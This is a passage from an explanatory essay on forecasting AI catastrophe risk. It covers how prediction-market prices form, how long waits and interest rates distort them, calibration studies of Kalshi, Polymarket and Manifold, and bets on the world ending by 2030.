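Karger replied, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that people who make decisions about AI already rely on unstated forecasts. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction must think the risk is large enough to be worth the time. If the probabilities are written down, other people can disagree with them. He said that both groups in the XPT might be wrong, but that their forecasts provide a starting point, like the inflation forecasts that central banks track.

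A simple calculation shows why a government can't avoid the issue by refusing to name a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster, p, satisfies

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which means p must be above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure because it costs too much is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

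The disagreement matters only when the threshold falls between the two estimates. The measure would pass at either of the XPT's figures, 0.38% or 3%. If it cost $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 1%, and the government would have to decide whom to believe. Participants in the XPT seem to have reasoned similarly. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

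This answers the claim that the probabilities are useless, but doesn't make them reliable. A government could use the XPT's range to check whether a cheap measure is worthwhile under almost any plausible estimate. It would be much harder to justify an expensive measure on the grounds that the experts' estimate was 3% and the threshold for acting was 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that a government may reject a measure that restricts people's freedom without adequate justification, even if its benefits exceed its costs.

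The uncertainty also applies to their own proposals. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction but, as a reader pointed out in the comments, that is hard to say with confidence if nobody can estimate the risk. Their claim is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they would have to justify it without past cases, a reliable theory or a relevant track record.

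## How a market price is formed and why distance distorts it

The XPT produced two very different estimates of the risk from AI and no agreed way to choose between them. A prediction market produces a single price, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can try to profit by correcting it. This incentive is strong when the event is a week away, but when it is ten years away, a trader may earn more by leaving the money in a savings account, even if the price is far off.

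### The order book

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) describes the order book for a Kalshi contract that paid $1 if US prices rose by more than 0.3% in April 2025. On May 7, six days before the government published the inflation figure, someone who wanted to trade immediately could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents.

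Every contract has a Yes side and a No side, and the two buyers together put up the $1 that the winner collects. The offer of Yes at 32 cents therefore came from a trader trying to buy No for 68 cents, and the offer of No at 72 cents came from a trader trying to buy Yes for 28 cents. The displayed price was 28 cents, the price of the last trade, but any price from 28 to 32 cents would have been a fair reading of the market.

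Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 40%. Buying Yes at 32 cents has an expected gain of 8 cents per contract, but traders were offering only $33.60 worth at that price. The next $3,336 worth cost 33 cents per contract. As the trader buys the cheapest offers, the price climbs toward 40 cents, unless the trader runs out of money or somebody who disagrees starts buying No. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this process can work even if many traders are irrational, as long as rational ones make the marginal trade, which sets the price.

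### Whose belief is the price?

People often treat the price as the traders' average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, show when this is exactly right. In their main model, traders have *logarithmic utility*, which means that they value each doubling of their wealth equally, however rich they already are. If q is a trader's probability and m is the price of Yes, the trader buys

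wealth × (q − m) / (m(1 − m))

Yes contracts. A negative number means buying that many No contracts.

Three traders with $1,000 each put the chance of some event at 20%, 30% and 70%. At a price of 40 cents, the third trader wants 1,250 Yes contracts, while the first two want 833 and 417 No contracts. Supply matches demand at this price, which also equals the average of their three estimates.

The average is weighted by wealth, so if the optimist had $3,000, the price would be 52 cents. Fortune (2024) reported that a single trader in France bet about $28 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket before the 2024 US presidential election. Weighting by wealth may improve the forecast if people become rich by being right, but they could also have got their money another way.

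Manski (2004) had already shown in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that the price need not equal the average belief. In his model, traders care only about their expected gain, so they spend their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. At a price of 75 cents, a $75 budget buys 100 Yes contracts or 300 No contracts. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, so three times as many traders must buy Yes as No. This means 75% of the traders must think the chance is above 75%. In general, the price equals the share of traders whose belief is higher than the price, if budgets are unrelated to beliefs. This remains true if traders move their beliefs part of the way toward the market price after seeing it.

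Manski gives the example of a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003. In October 2002 it cost 75 cents. If the 75% of traders who bought Yes thought the chance was barely above 75% and everyone else thought it was zero, the average belief was 56%. If the buyers were certain and everyone else thought the chance was just below 75%, the average was 94%. For any price m, the average belief lies between m² and 2m − m².

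For a rare event, this range is narrow in percentage points but very wide in proportion. A price of 2 cents is compatible with an average belief between 0.04% and 3.96%, which differ by a factor of 99. The extinction forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts differed by only a factor of eight.

These limits require odd distributions of belief. With more ordinary ones, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was typically within about a percentage point of the average belief, although the gap was largest near zero and $1. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls showed 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Under all the assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average belief came out close to 55%.

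*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Manski had refuted a claim nobody made. Supporters of prediction markets say that the price is a good predictor of the event, not that it equals the average belief. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for trusting a price depend on how accurate such prices have been, and few markets on distant events have resolved.

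### What ten years does to a price

The models so far ignore the wait between buying a contract and collecting the money. If a trader can earn interest at a rate r elsewhere, $1 in T years is worth only 1/(1 + r)^T today. To someone who thinks the event has a probability of q and plans to hold the contract until it resolves,

Yes is worth q/(1 + r)^T today

No is worth (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T today

The two present values add up to less than $1, but the two buyers together have to pay the full $1 at the start. The trader gains by buying Yes only if its price m is below q/(1 + r)^T, and by buying No only if m is above 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T. At any price in between, the trader does better by not buying either.

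If everyone agrees that an event ten years away has a 2% chance, and the interest rate is 4%, then a $1 Yes contract is worth 1.4 cents today and a $1 No contract is worth 66 cents, since 1.04¹⁰ is about 1.48. Traders gain by buying Yes only below about 1.4 cents, and by buying No only when Yes costs more than about 34 cents, so any price in between can persist. Even if every trader knows that a Yes price of 20 cents is ten times what a 2% chance implies, correcting it means paying 80 cents for a No contract that returns at most $1 in ten years, or 2.3% a year, when a savings account pays 4%.

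For an event with a 90% chance, Yes is worth 61 cents and No is worth 6.8 cents, so any Yes price between 61 and 93 cents can persist. The table shows the range for other waiting times, also at 4% interest.

| Years until resolution | Prices that can persist for a 2% event | Prices that can persist for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 5.8 cents | 86.5 to 90.4 cents |
| 5 | 1.6 to 19.5 cents | 74.0 to 91.8 cents |
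| 10 | 1.4 to 33.8 cents | 60.8 to 93.2 cents |
| 25 | 0.8 to 63.2 cents | 33.8 to 96.2 cents |

The width of the range of prices that can persist depends only on the interest rate and the wait. Most of the range lies above the true probability for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. With a 25-year wait, a price of 50 cents could persist whether the true probability was 2% or 90%.

A distant payoff date also makes it hard to find anyone to trade with. In the ten-year case, someone who believes the chance is 2% will buy No only when Yes costs at least 34 cents, and a buyer will pay that much for Yes only if they think the chance is at least 50%. Two people who plan to hold their contracts to the end will trade only if their probabilities differ by at least (1 + r)^T − 1, which is 4 percentage points for a one-year contract and 48 for a ten-year one.

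### Page and Clemen's model

Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added this cost of waiting to Manski's market. If the market price is m, the interest rate is r and the payout is T years away, traders stay out when the probability they give the event lies between 1 − (1 − m)(1 + r)^T and m(1 + r)^T.

At a price of 80 cents, with b at 1.1 (about two and a half years at 4%), people stay out if they think the chance is between 78% and 88%. This excludes potential buyers of Yes whose estimates are up to 8 points above the price, but only those potential sellers whose estimates are within 2 points below it. If beliefs bunch around some central value, as they usually do, more buyers than sellers drop out and the price falls. At 20 cents, people stay out if their estimates are between 12% and 22%, so more sellers drop out and the price rises.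 The result is the *favourite-longshot bias*, in which prices are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones.

The next table applies the model to a market in which traders' beliefs run from 70% to 100% and are most common around 85%.

| Wait, at 4% interest | Price of Yes | Share of traders who take part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 cents | 100% |
| 2.4 years | 78.9 cents | 49% |
| 4.6 years | 77.9 cents | 12% |
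| 6.7 years or more | No trade | 0% |

The price starts below the average belief of 85%, for the reason Manski gives. A longer wait lowers it by less than 2 cents but drives away most of the traders. When the wait is 4.6 years longer, only people who put the chance above 93% or below 73% still trade, so the price no longer depends directly on the beliefs of the moderate majority.

Page and Clemen found the bias in prices from Intrade, an online exchange, especially in contracts with more than 100 days to run. However, they also saw trades that their model rules out. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should buy either side of a one-year contract for more than 95 cents, so Yes should never trade below 5 cents or above 95. Page and Clemen suggest that some of the customers who traded at such prices enjoyed gambling, or wanted to use the price to send the public a signal.

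Over ten years at 4% annual interest, the same reasoning rules out every price below 32 cents or above 68. If a ten-year contract on an AI disaster trades at 3 cents, at least one side must be trading for some reason other than to hold the contract for profit.

### Paying traders to wait

The most direct remedy is for the exchange to pay interest on the money in open positions. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on both cash and positions, down from 4.05% when it introduced the payments. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers access to several exchanges, was paying 3.13% on its forecast contracts in July 2026.

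Such payments greatly narrow the range of prices that can persist. Suppose a trader who could get 4% elsewhere holds a contract on the 2% event at Kalshi for ten years and leaves the interest in the account, while the contract's price stays steady. The range shrinks from 1.4–34 cents to about 1.9–8.4 cents. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, and pays it only to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. A trader who expects to earn 7% a year from shares would still ignore any price between 1.3 and 37 cents.

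Polymarket pays 4% interest, but only on contracts it selects. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* says that anyone holding other contracts "gets nothing". In March 2026 the list of selected contracts contained 13 political events, such as the 2028 presidential election, and nothing about AI. The company paid the interest out of its own treasury and reserved the right to limit the total.

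Ordinary interest may not be enough to remove the bias. Intrade paid the bank rate on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the bias there. They suggest that good traders lose more than interest when their money is stuck in one contract. A trader who makes 2% per trade can earn more than 10% from five quick trades.

Contracts could also pay out in an asset that earns interest. Polymarket's traders put up a token that Polymarket backs with USDC, a cryptocurrency worth one dollar. The companies that issue such coins hold mostly US government debt and have generally kept the interest (Fortune, 2024). If a contract instead paid one share of a fund that held government debt and reinvested the interest, a trader who would have owned the fund anyway would lose nothing by waiting. The 2% event could then trade at close to 0.02 shares.

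The choice of asset matters, though. Imagine a contract that pays one share of a stock market fund if AGI arrives by some date. Traders give this a 20% chance and think that AGI would make the fund worth twice as much as it otherwise would be. Because the winners collect exactly when shares are most valuable, the fair price in shares is

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.33

Anyone who read this as a 33% chance of AGI would be badly misled. As Wolfers and Zitzewitz note, contracts in dollars have a similar problem whenever the event changes how much traders value money. A catastrophe, for example, might make money worthless.

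On a play-money site, the operator can give traders interest-free loans equal to their stakes, because the currency costs nothing to create. Someone who buys No for 80 cents on the 2% event then expects to gain 18 cents without giving up any other bet. However, traders with easy credit may take on bets they can't cover. A real-money exchange would have to charge interest on its loans, which would bring back the original problem.

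### Selling before the end

Traders can sell a contract before the ten years are up. If the price of Yes on the 2% event falls from 20 cents to 10 within a year, a person who bought No for 80 cents can sell it for 90 and make 12.5%. This gives traders a reason to correct an error early, but only if they expect others to correct it soon afterwards.

The trader's profit now depends on next year's price instead of what happens in ten years. If exciting news about AI is likely to push Yes from 20 cents to 30, a trader who is certain the event will never happen may still buy Yes and sell it to a newcomer. The price can then be a reasonable forecast of next year's enthusiasm but a poor one of the event.

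The approaching deadline does eventually force the price down. By the start of the final year, traders have a reason to buy No if Yes on the 2% event is above 5.8 cents. But someone who bought No for 80 cents nine years earlier and sold it then for 94 cents would have earned only 1.8% a year. So knowing that the market will eventually correct an error isn't enough to make it worthwhile to correct it now.

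### Fees, small markets and exchanges that close

Kalshi charges each side a fee of 0.07 × m(1 − m) dollars per contract, where m is the price in dollars, according to Bürgi and colleagues. The fee is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. At a price of 2 cents it is only 0.14 cents, but that adds 7% to the cost of buying Yes. Polymarket uses a formula of the same form but charges nothing on geopolitical markets. Over ten years, either fee matters much less than lost interest.

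An exchange's minimum price is a bigger obstacle for rare events. The minimum is 1 cent on Kalshi and 2 cents for Interactive Brokers' forecast contracts, so neither could show the 0.38% chance of extinction by AI that the XPT superforecasters estimated.

Small markets are also easy to move. In Kalshi's inflation market, less than $50 would have bought everything on offer at the best Yes price, even though the result was only six days away. Page and Clemen found no sign that low trading volume made the favourite-longshot bias worse, but they excluded the least active markets. They also describe several experiments in which markets recovered from attempts to distort the price, but other researchers reported successful manipulation on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange run by the University of Iowa.

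The Iowa exchange limited each trader to a $500 position. A person who knew that a 50-cent contract was worth 55 cents could buy 1,000 of them and expect to make $50, which hardly pays for a day of research. Kalshi has no such legally binding limit, so an expert there can earn more from being right, if enough people take the other side.

A ten-year contract is useful only if the exchange lasts ten years. Intrade closed in 2013. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Polymarket spent four years out of the US market before it began a campaign to return. If traders see a 3% chance each year that an exchange will fail and lose their money, No on the 2% event is worth only 49 cents today instead of 66. Traders would then gain by buying No only if Yes cost more than 51 cents.

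Even an exchange that survives may not settle the contract as traders expected. Under Kalshi's rules, if missing data make it impossible to determine the outcome, the exchange decides how to divide the money between the two sides. Data are more likely to go missing over ten years than over a week, especially if the contract depends on a benchmark that developers have stopped using.

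## How well market prices have matched outcomes

Traders forgo interest on money tied up in a contract that resolves far in the future, which gives them a reason to leave a wrong price uncorrected. Researchers can measure how far prices were from the truth only for contracts that have resolved. They have now done this for hundreds of thousands of contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, but most of those contracts lasted days or weeks and had nothing to do with AI.

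### Two ways to measure calibration

The simplest way to check calibration is to group contracts by price and count how many paid out. If 1,000 unrelated contracts cost about 70 cents and 830 of them paid $1, the price was too low. With only 20 contracts, anything from 10 to 18 payouts would be unsurprising even if 70% was the right probability.

The other way is to fit one curve to all the prices. The *logit* of a probability P is the logarithm of its odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero at 50%. Researchers look for the values of a and b that best fit

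logit(P) = a + b × logit(price)

where P is the chance that a contract at that price pays out. Prices are calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. If the slope b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot bias. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The intercept a captures errors in one direction, so a negative value generally means that Yes costs too much.

### Calibration by subject and time left

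The largest study of this kind, Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), covers 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. Le dropped prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, then fitted the curve separately for six subjects and nine bands of time left. The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
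|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. (Le averaged over finer groups that also separate trades by size, so these figures differ slightly from the averages of the columns.)

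Le gives the example of a political contract that costs 70 cents a week before it resolves. The odds at that price are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If the intercept is zero, the formula raises these odds to the power of the slope, 1.83, which gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. The intercept for politics is close to zero on average but not in every group. An intercept of the largest size Le found in politics would change the probability to 74% or 89%, depending on its sign.

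The difference between subjects doesn't depend on the choice of curve. Using a more flexible method, Le estimated that among contracts priced at 75 cents, political ones paid out 89% of the time and weather ones 69%. Le suggests that traders with strong, opposing convictions keep political prices near 50 cents, and that weather traders overreact to forecasts.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found a similar problem in bets on daily maximum temperatures. In the last 12 hours, the most likely outcomes were overpriced. But adjusting prices for the bias did not improve the forecasts by a statistically significant amount. Someone who replaces 70% with 83% may likewise gain less than the formula implies.

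Le's slopes are also less certain than one would expect from 353 million trades, because thousands of trades can concern one event. The Kalshi political results come from about 850 events. Allowing for this makes the standard errors about 50 times as large, so 2,500 trades provide roughly as much information as one independent trade. Le estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise.

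The slope also differed between the two exchanges. For political contracts with over a month left, it was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket, so a price of 70 cents would correspond to an 81% chance on Kalshi and a 71% chance on Polymarket.

Long contracts may cover different questions from short ones, so Le also looked at 2,859 contracts that people traded more than a month before the end, during the last day, and in between. The slope for politics was still higher beyond a month (1.63) than in the last day (1.34), as was the slope for sports (1.37 compared with 0.89). In those two subjects, at least, the time left seems to matter in itself. The results for crypto and weather were erratic because few of those contracts last so long.

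Grouping trades into long time periods can hide large changes in how well prices match outcomes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. With 30 minutes to four hours left, prices closely matched how often teams won. In the last ten minutes, ice hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Le's slope of 1.10 covers the whole last hour of sports contracts, so it doesn't show this change.

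### What cheap contracts returned

Bürgi and colleagues measured the bias by calculating buyers' profits and losses on 46,282 Kalshi contracts, each with at least $1,000 of trading. They used the last price each day for up to ten days before the market closed. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

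Forgone interest can't explain a 60% loss within ten days. Page and Clemen had found no significant bias on Intrade when contracts were close to resolving. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders who post offers demand a profit from those who accept them, and that this profit and Kalshi's fees are larger relative to the price of a cheap contract. As they expected, buyers who accepted an offer showed a stronger bias than those who posted their own.

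Such losses can be almost invisible on a calibration chart. If 5-cent contracts pay out 2% of the time, the error is only three percentage points, but buyers lose 60% of their money. The same three-point error at 70 cents would cost them about 4%. The proportional error matters to anyone who uses a price to estimate the risk of a rare disaster, because a 5-cent price would make a 2% risk look two and a half times as large as it is.

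How closely Polymarket prices have matched outcomes depends on how researchers weight the contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a resolved market, they calculated the return from holding the contract to the end.

| Weighting | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
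|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Cheap contracts did worse in events that had many contracts and in events that attracted a lot of money. Counting every event equally gives both kinds of event less weight, which turns the loss into a gain. The estimated loss is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

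All three weightings are valid. The first matters to an investor who bought every contract in proportion to the money traded. Someone reading a single price as a forecast should probably rely more on the third, since 20 contracts on the release date of one AI model are not 20 separate tests of the market. Under the third weighting, Polymarket's cheap contracts were not overpriced on average.

Differences in weighting may also explain why studies have reached different results for political markets. Le found that these markets were by far the worst calibrated, but Bürgi and colleagues found no statistically significant tendency for political prices to sit too close to 50%. Le's slopes give large trades more influence, and in Kalshi's political markets the slope was 1.74 for large trades and 1.19 for single-contract trades. Bürgi and colleagues counted each daily price once. About two-thirds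 of their prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, and Le excluded many prices in those ranges.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe side with Le on politics, where cheap contracts lost 46% per dollar. In sports they found no clear bias.

Heavy trading doesn't reliably remove the bias either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided purchases into four groups by how much trading had already taken place in the market, and buyers of cheap contracts lost the most, 29%, in the group with the most trading. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that busier markets on Kalshi and Polymarket were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship between trading and accuracy in shorter ones.

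### Manifold overestimates Yes

The August 2026 blog post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compared prices with outcomes in Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets, leaving out those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. On average, prices were too high by about 8 percentage points three days after a market opened, 6 points halfway through and 1 point three days before resolution.

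In the early snapshot, Yes was overpriced at every price level. This differs from the favourite-longshot bias, which would make high prices too low. The blogger attributes much of the overpricing to 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved Yes. Few AI questions are much like New Year's resolutions, so it would be a mistake to subtract 8 points from the price of every new AI market on Manifold.

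The blogger also calculated skill scores, with the overall frequency of Yes as the baseline. For markets that took about a year to resolve, early prices were hardly better than that baseline.

However, a commenter pointed out that the blogger had selected markets using facts that nobody knew when traders set the early prices, such as how long each market would last. Manifold overwrites the planned closing date when a market resolves early, so the problem is hard to fix. The blogger agreed and said the post would go back to draft. These figures are therefore rough, and a corrected version could give a different size for the early bias.

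### Averaging a price over a contract's life

Some calibration charts use a contract's average price over its whole life. Suppose a company will announce in June whether it will release a model this year, and traders correctly think the chances are even. The contract costs 50 cents until the announcement, then almost $1 or almost nothing for an equally long period afterward.

The average price is about 75 cents if the answer is Yes and 25 cents if it is No. On a chart of these averages, prices would look far too close to 50%, because all of the 75-cent contracts pay out and none of the 25-cent ones do. Yet every price was right at the time.

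wasabipesto, in *Calibration City*, describes a website that let users choose between this average and the price at a specific point. The price at the midpoint avoids the problem in the example but can cause another. If a contract on AGI within ten years resolves Yes after two, its midpoint is at the end of the first year. If it resolves No, its midpoint is at the end of the fifth. The chart then compares prices from different stages, and nobody could have known which stage was the midpoint when it happened. It is safer to choose a calendar date in advance and use the price of every contract open on that date.

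### What the records say about AI contracts

No published study appears to have measured the calibration of real-money AI contracts separately. Le's six subject categories don't include technology. For Polymarket, Le grouped technology launches with celebrity events and jokes under "Other" and left that group out of the comparison.

We can't assume that one subject's slope applies to another. With over a month left, a 70-cent price on Kalshi corresponds to a 69% chance at the entertainment slope and an 81% chance at the sports slope. When Le predicted one subject's slopes from those of the other five, the predictions were poor.

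The closest evidence on AI contracts comes from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who studied 3,656 resolved Polymarket contracts in a "Tech" category. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 21% when every contract was weighted equally and 19% when every dollar was weighted equally, although the second result could be due to chance. This suggests that Polymarket contracts on unlikely technology events are overpriced, but the category isn't limited to AI and the study doesn't separate its results by time left until resolution.

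*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), a play-money exchange's report on its own accuracy, gives Brier scores for science, technology and health of 0.103 on Polymarket and 0.192 on Kalshi. These are based on only about 28 and 37 markets, respectively, and the questions differed, so the scores don't show which exchange forecasts technology better.

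Manifold has many more resolved AI markets. The table gives skill scores from the August check (higher is better). Some markets have several tags.

| Tag | Markets | Three days after opening | Midpoint | Three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
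| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Early prices on AI were less informative than those on US politics, much as Metaculus did worse on AI than on other topics. By the last three days, the gap between AI and politics prices had almost disappeared. But these figures measure skill rather than calibration, and they have the selection problem that the commenter identified.

An Asterisk article counted only several dozen contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket about which company would have the best AI model on a given date, with $25 million of trading. Kalshi's weekly version uses rankings from Arena, a site where people vote on models. The article's author, who runs an AI forecasting company, considers these contracts too poor to help anyone make a decision. Even perfectly accurate prices for next week's leader would be little evidence of whether AI will automate most jobs.

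#### Five weeks and ten years

Le's longest band, "over a month", groups contracts that have five weeks left with contracts that have three years left. The Kalshi data cover July 2021 to December 2025, so no contract in them can have run for more than four and a half years.

Extending the trend to ten years would be guesswork, and the answer would depend on the slope. A 10-cent price means a 10% chance at a slope of 1, about 5% at 1.32 and about 1% at 2. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) shows how such an extension can go wrong. An older model of the effect of waiting, extended to two years, implies errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%, which the paper calls implausible.

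Studies of calibration also have to leave out contracts that haven't resolved, which can distort the results for questions with distant deadlines. Suppose there are 100 contracts on unrelated events, each with a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and each contract costs 30 cents. If the yearly chance is constant, about seven of the events will have happened after two years. Those seven contracts have resolved Yes, and the other 93 are still open because they can't resolve No until the deadline. A researcher who studied only the resolved contracts would find that all seven paid out and conclude that the price was much too low.

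In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, about 10% of the money spent on technology contracts was in markets that hadn't resolved. These markets probably include many of the questions that take longest to resolve.

#### Why a good average can't certify one price

Calibration is measured across many prices, most of them from short contracts. Servan-Schreiber reports that 88% of the 347,373 Kalshi markets in one calibration chart had a price between 45 and 50 cents at their midpoint, mostly because Kalshi lists so many short, repetitive contracts with nearly even odds. Kalshi's other markets were also well calibrated, but its average error would have looked good almost regardless of how they did.

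Suppose an exchange has 10,000 weekly contracts with perfect prices and 10 ten-year contracts that cost 20 cents when the true chance is 2%. Once all of them have resolved, the average error is less than 0.02 percentage points. The exchange could truthfully advertise excellent calibration even though it overstated every long-range risk tenfold.

Ryan Kidd, who helped fund Calibration City, worried that short markets that had already closed might not represent the long-range AI questions he cared about most. The site's creator agreed that accuracy on those questions might not match past performance.

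One resolved ten-year contract wouldn't settle whether the 20-cent price or the 2% estimate was more accurate. If the event doesn't happen, the Bayes factor is 0.98/0.80, or only about 1.2 in favour of the 2% estimate. Twenty unrelated contracts at that price would be a much better test, since the chance that all of them resolve No would be about 1% if 20% was right and 67% if 2% was right. But contracts on AI tend to depend on the same advances, so twenty of them would provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones, and the results would still take ten years.

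## Bets and markets on catastrophe and on transformative AI

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out. Yes wins only if the buyer is dead, so a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 30% has no more reason to buy Yes than one who puts it at zero. No pays $1 in every case where anyone is alive to spend it. Ignoring interest, a trader who would otherwise leave the money in an account until the deadline should pay almost $1 for No, whatever they believe about the risk. The price of Yes would therefore stay close to zero even if every trader thought the risk was high.

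Forecasts that involve no money have the same problem. In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was that there was a 1% chance of humans being extinct five years after AGI. If q is a forecaster's real belief, p is the number they enter, and only survivors keep score, the expected log penalty is

−(1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Forecasts of human extinction can only be scored if humanity survives, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe. A scoring rule that normally rewards honesty therefore no longer does. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and says so gets a penalty of 0.105 if humanity survives. Entering 0.1%, the lowest number Metaculus accepts, cuts the penalty to 0.001.

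Forecasters may still have answered honestly, since points on a website are a weak reason to lie. But the 1% is a median, and individual forecasts varied widely. In October 2024, when 70 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%. If four-fifths of them had answered 1%, the rest must have averaged 62%.

### Paying the pessimist first

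A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays in advance, because the pessimist can then spend the money before the world ends. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful and had won all his previous public bets, gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow or invest at a real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation. With a chance p that the world ends, the bet breaks even for him when

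$100 = (1 − p) × $200 / (1 + r)¹³

which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of the world ending by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Someone who cares only about the money should take Yudkowsky's side if they think the chance of doom by 2030 is above the break-even figure, and Caplan's side if they think it is below. At a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky's accepting the bet would imply that he thought doom by 2030 was more than 35% likely. At 5%, it would imply only that he thought it was more than 6% likely. Someone paying credit card interest of 10% above inflation should take the $100 even if they are certain that the world will survive.

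The terms therefore don't reveal either man's probability unless we know what else he could have done with the money. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 and joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

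The resolution criteria are unusually clear but narrow. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so he would still win after an AI disaster that killed 99% of humanity. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

One commenter thought the value of the bet depended most on whether both sides would remember and bother to settle it in 2030. Another said Caplan should also allow for the risk that Yudkowsky would default. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere and was sure of being paid if the world survived, he would break even at a 35% chance of doom. A 20% chance of default would lower that to 19%.

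Caplan has since bet against a second pessimist, Greg Colburn (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He paid Colburn $250 in 2026, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years is a return of at least 19% a year. Using four years in the formula gives Colburn a break-even chance of doom of about 46% at a 2% interest rate and 39% at 5%. Because the wait is shorter, this chance is much less sensitive to the interest rate than in the first bet, which makes this bet better evidence of the pessimist's beliefs. Even so, Colburn may have wanted to make a public statement, and $250 is a small price for publicity.

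#### Why not borrow from a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan in 2017 how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. If a bank would lend Colburn $250 at 8% above inflation, he would owe about $340 after four years. He would owe Caplan $500, and he wouldn't have to repay either one if the world ended. The bet is therefore a bad loan, but it is useful because it puts Caplan and Colburn's disagreement on record with a date attached.

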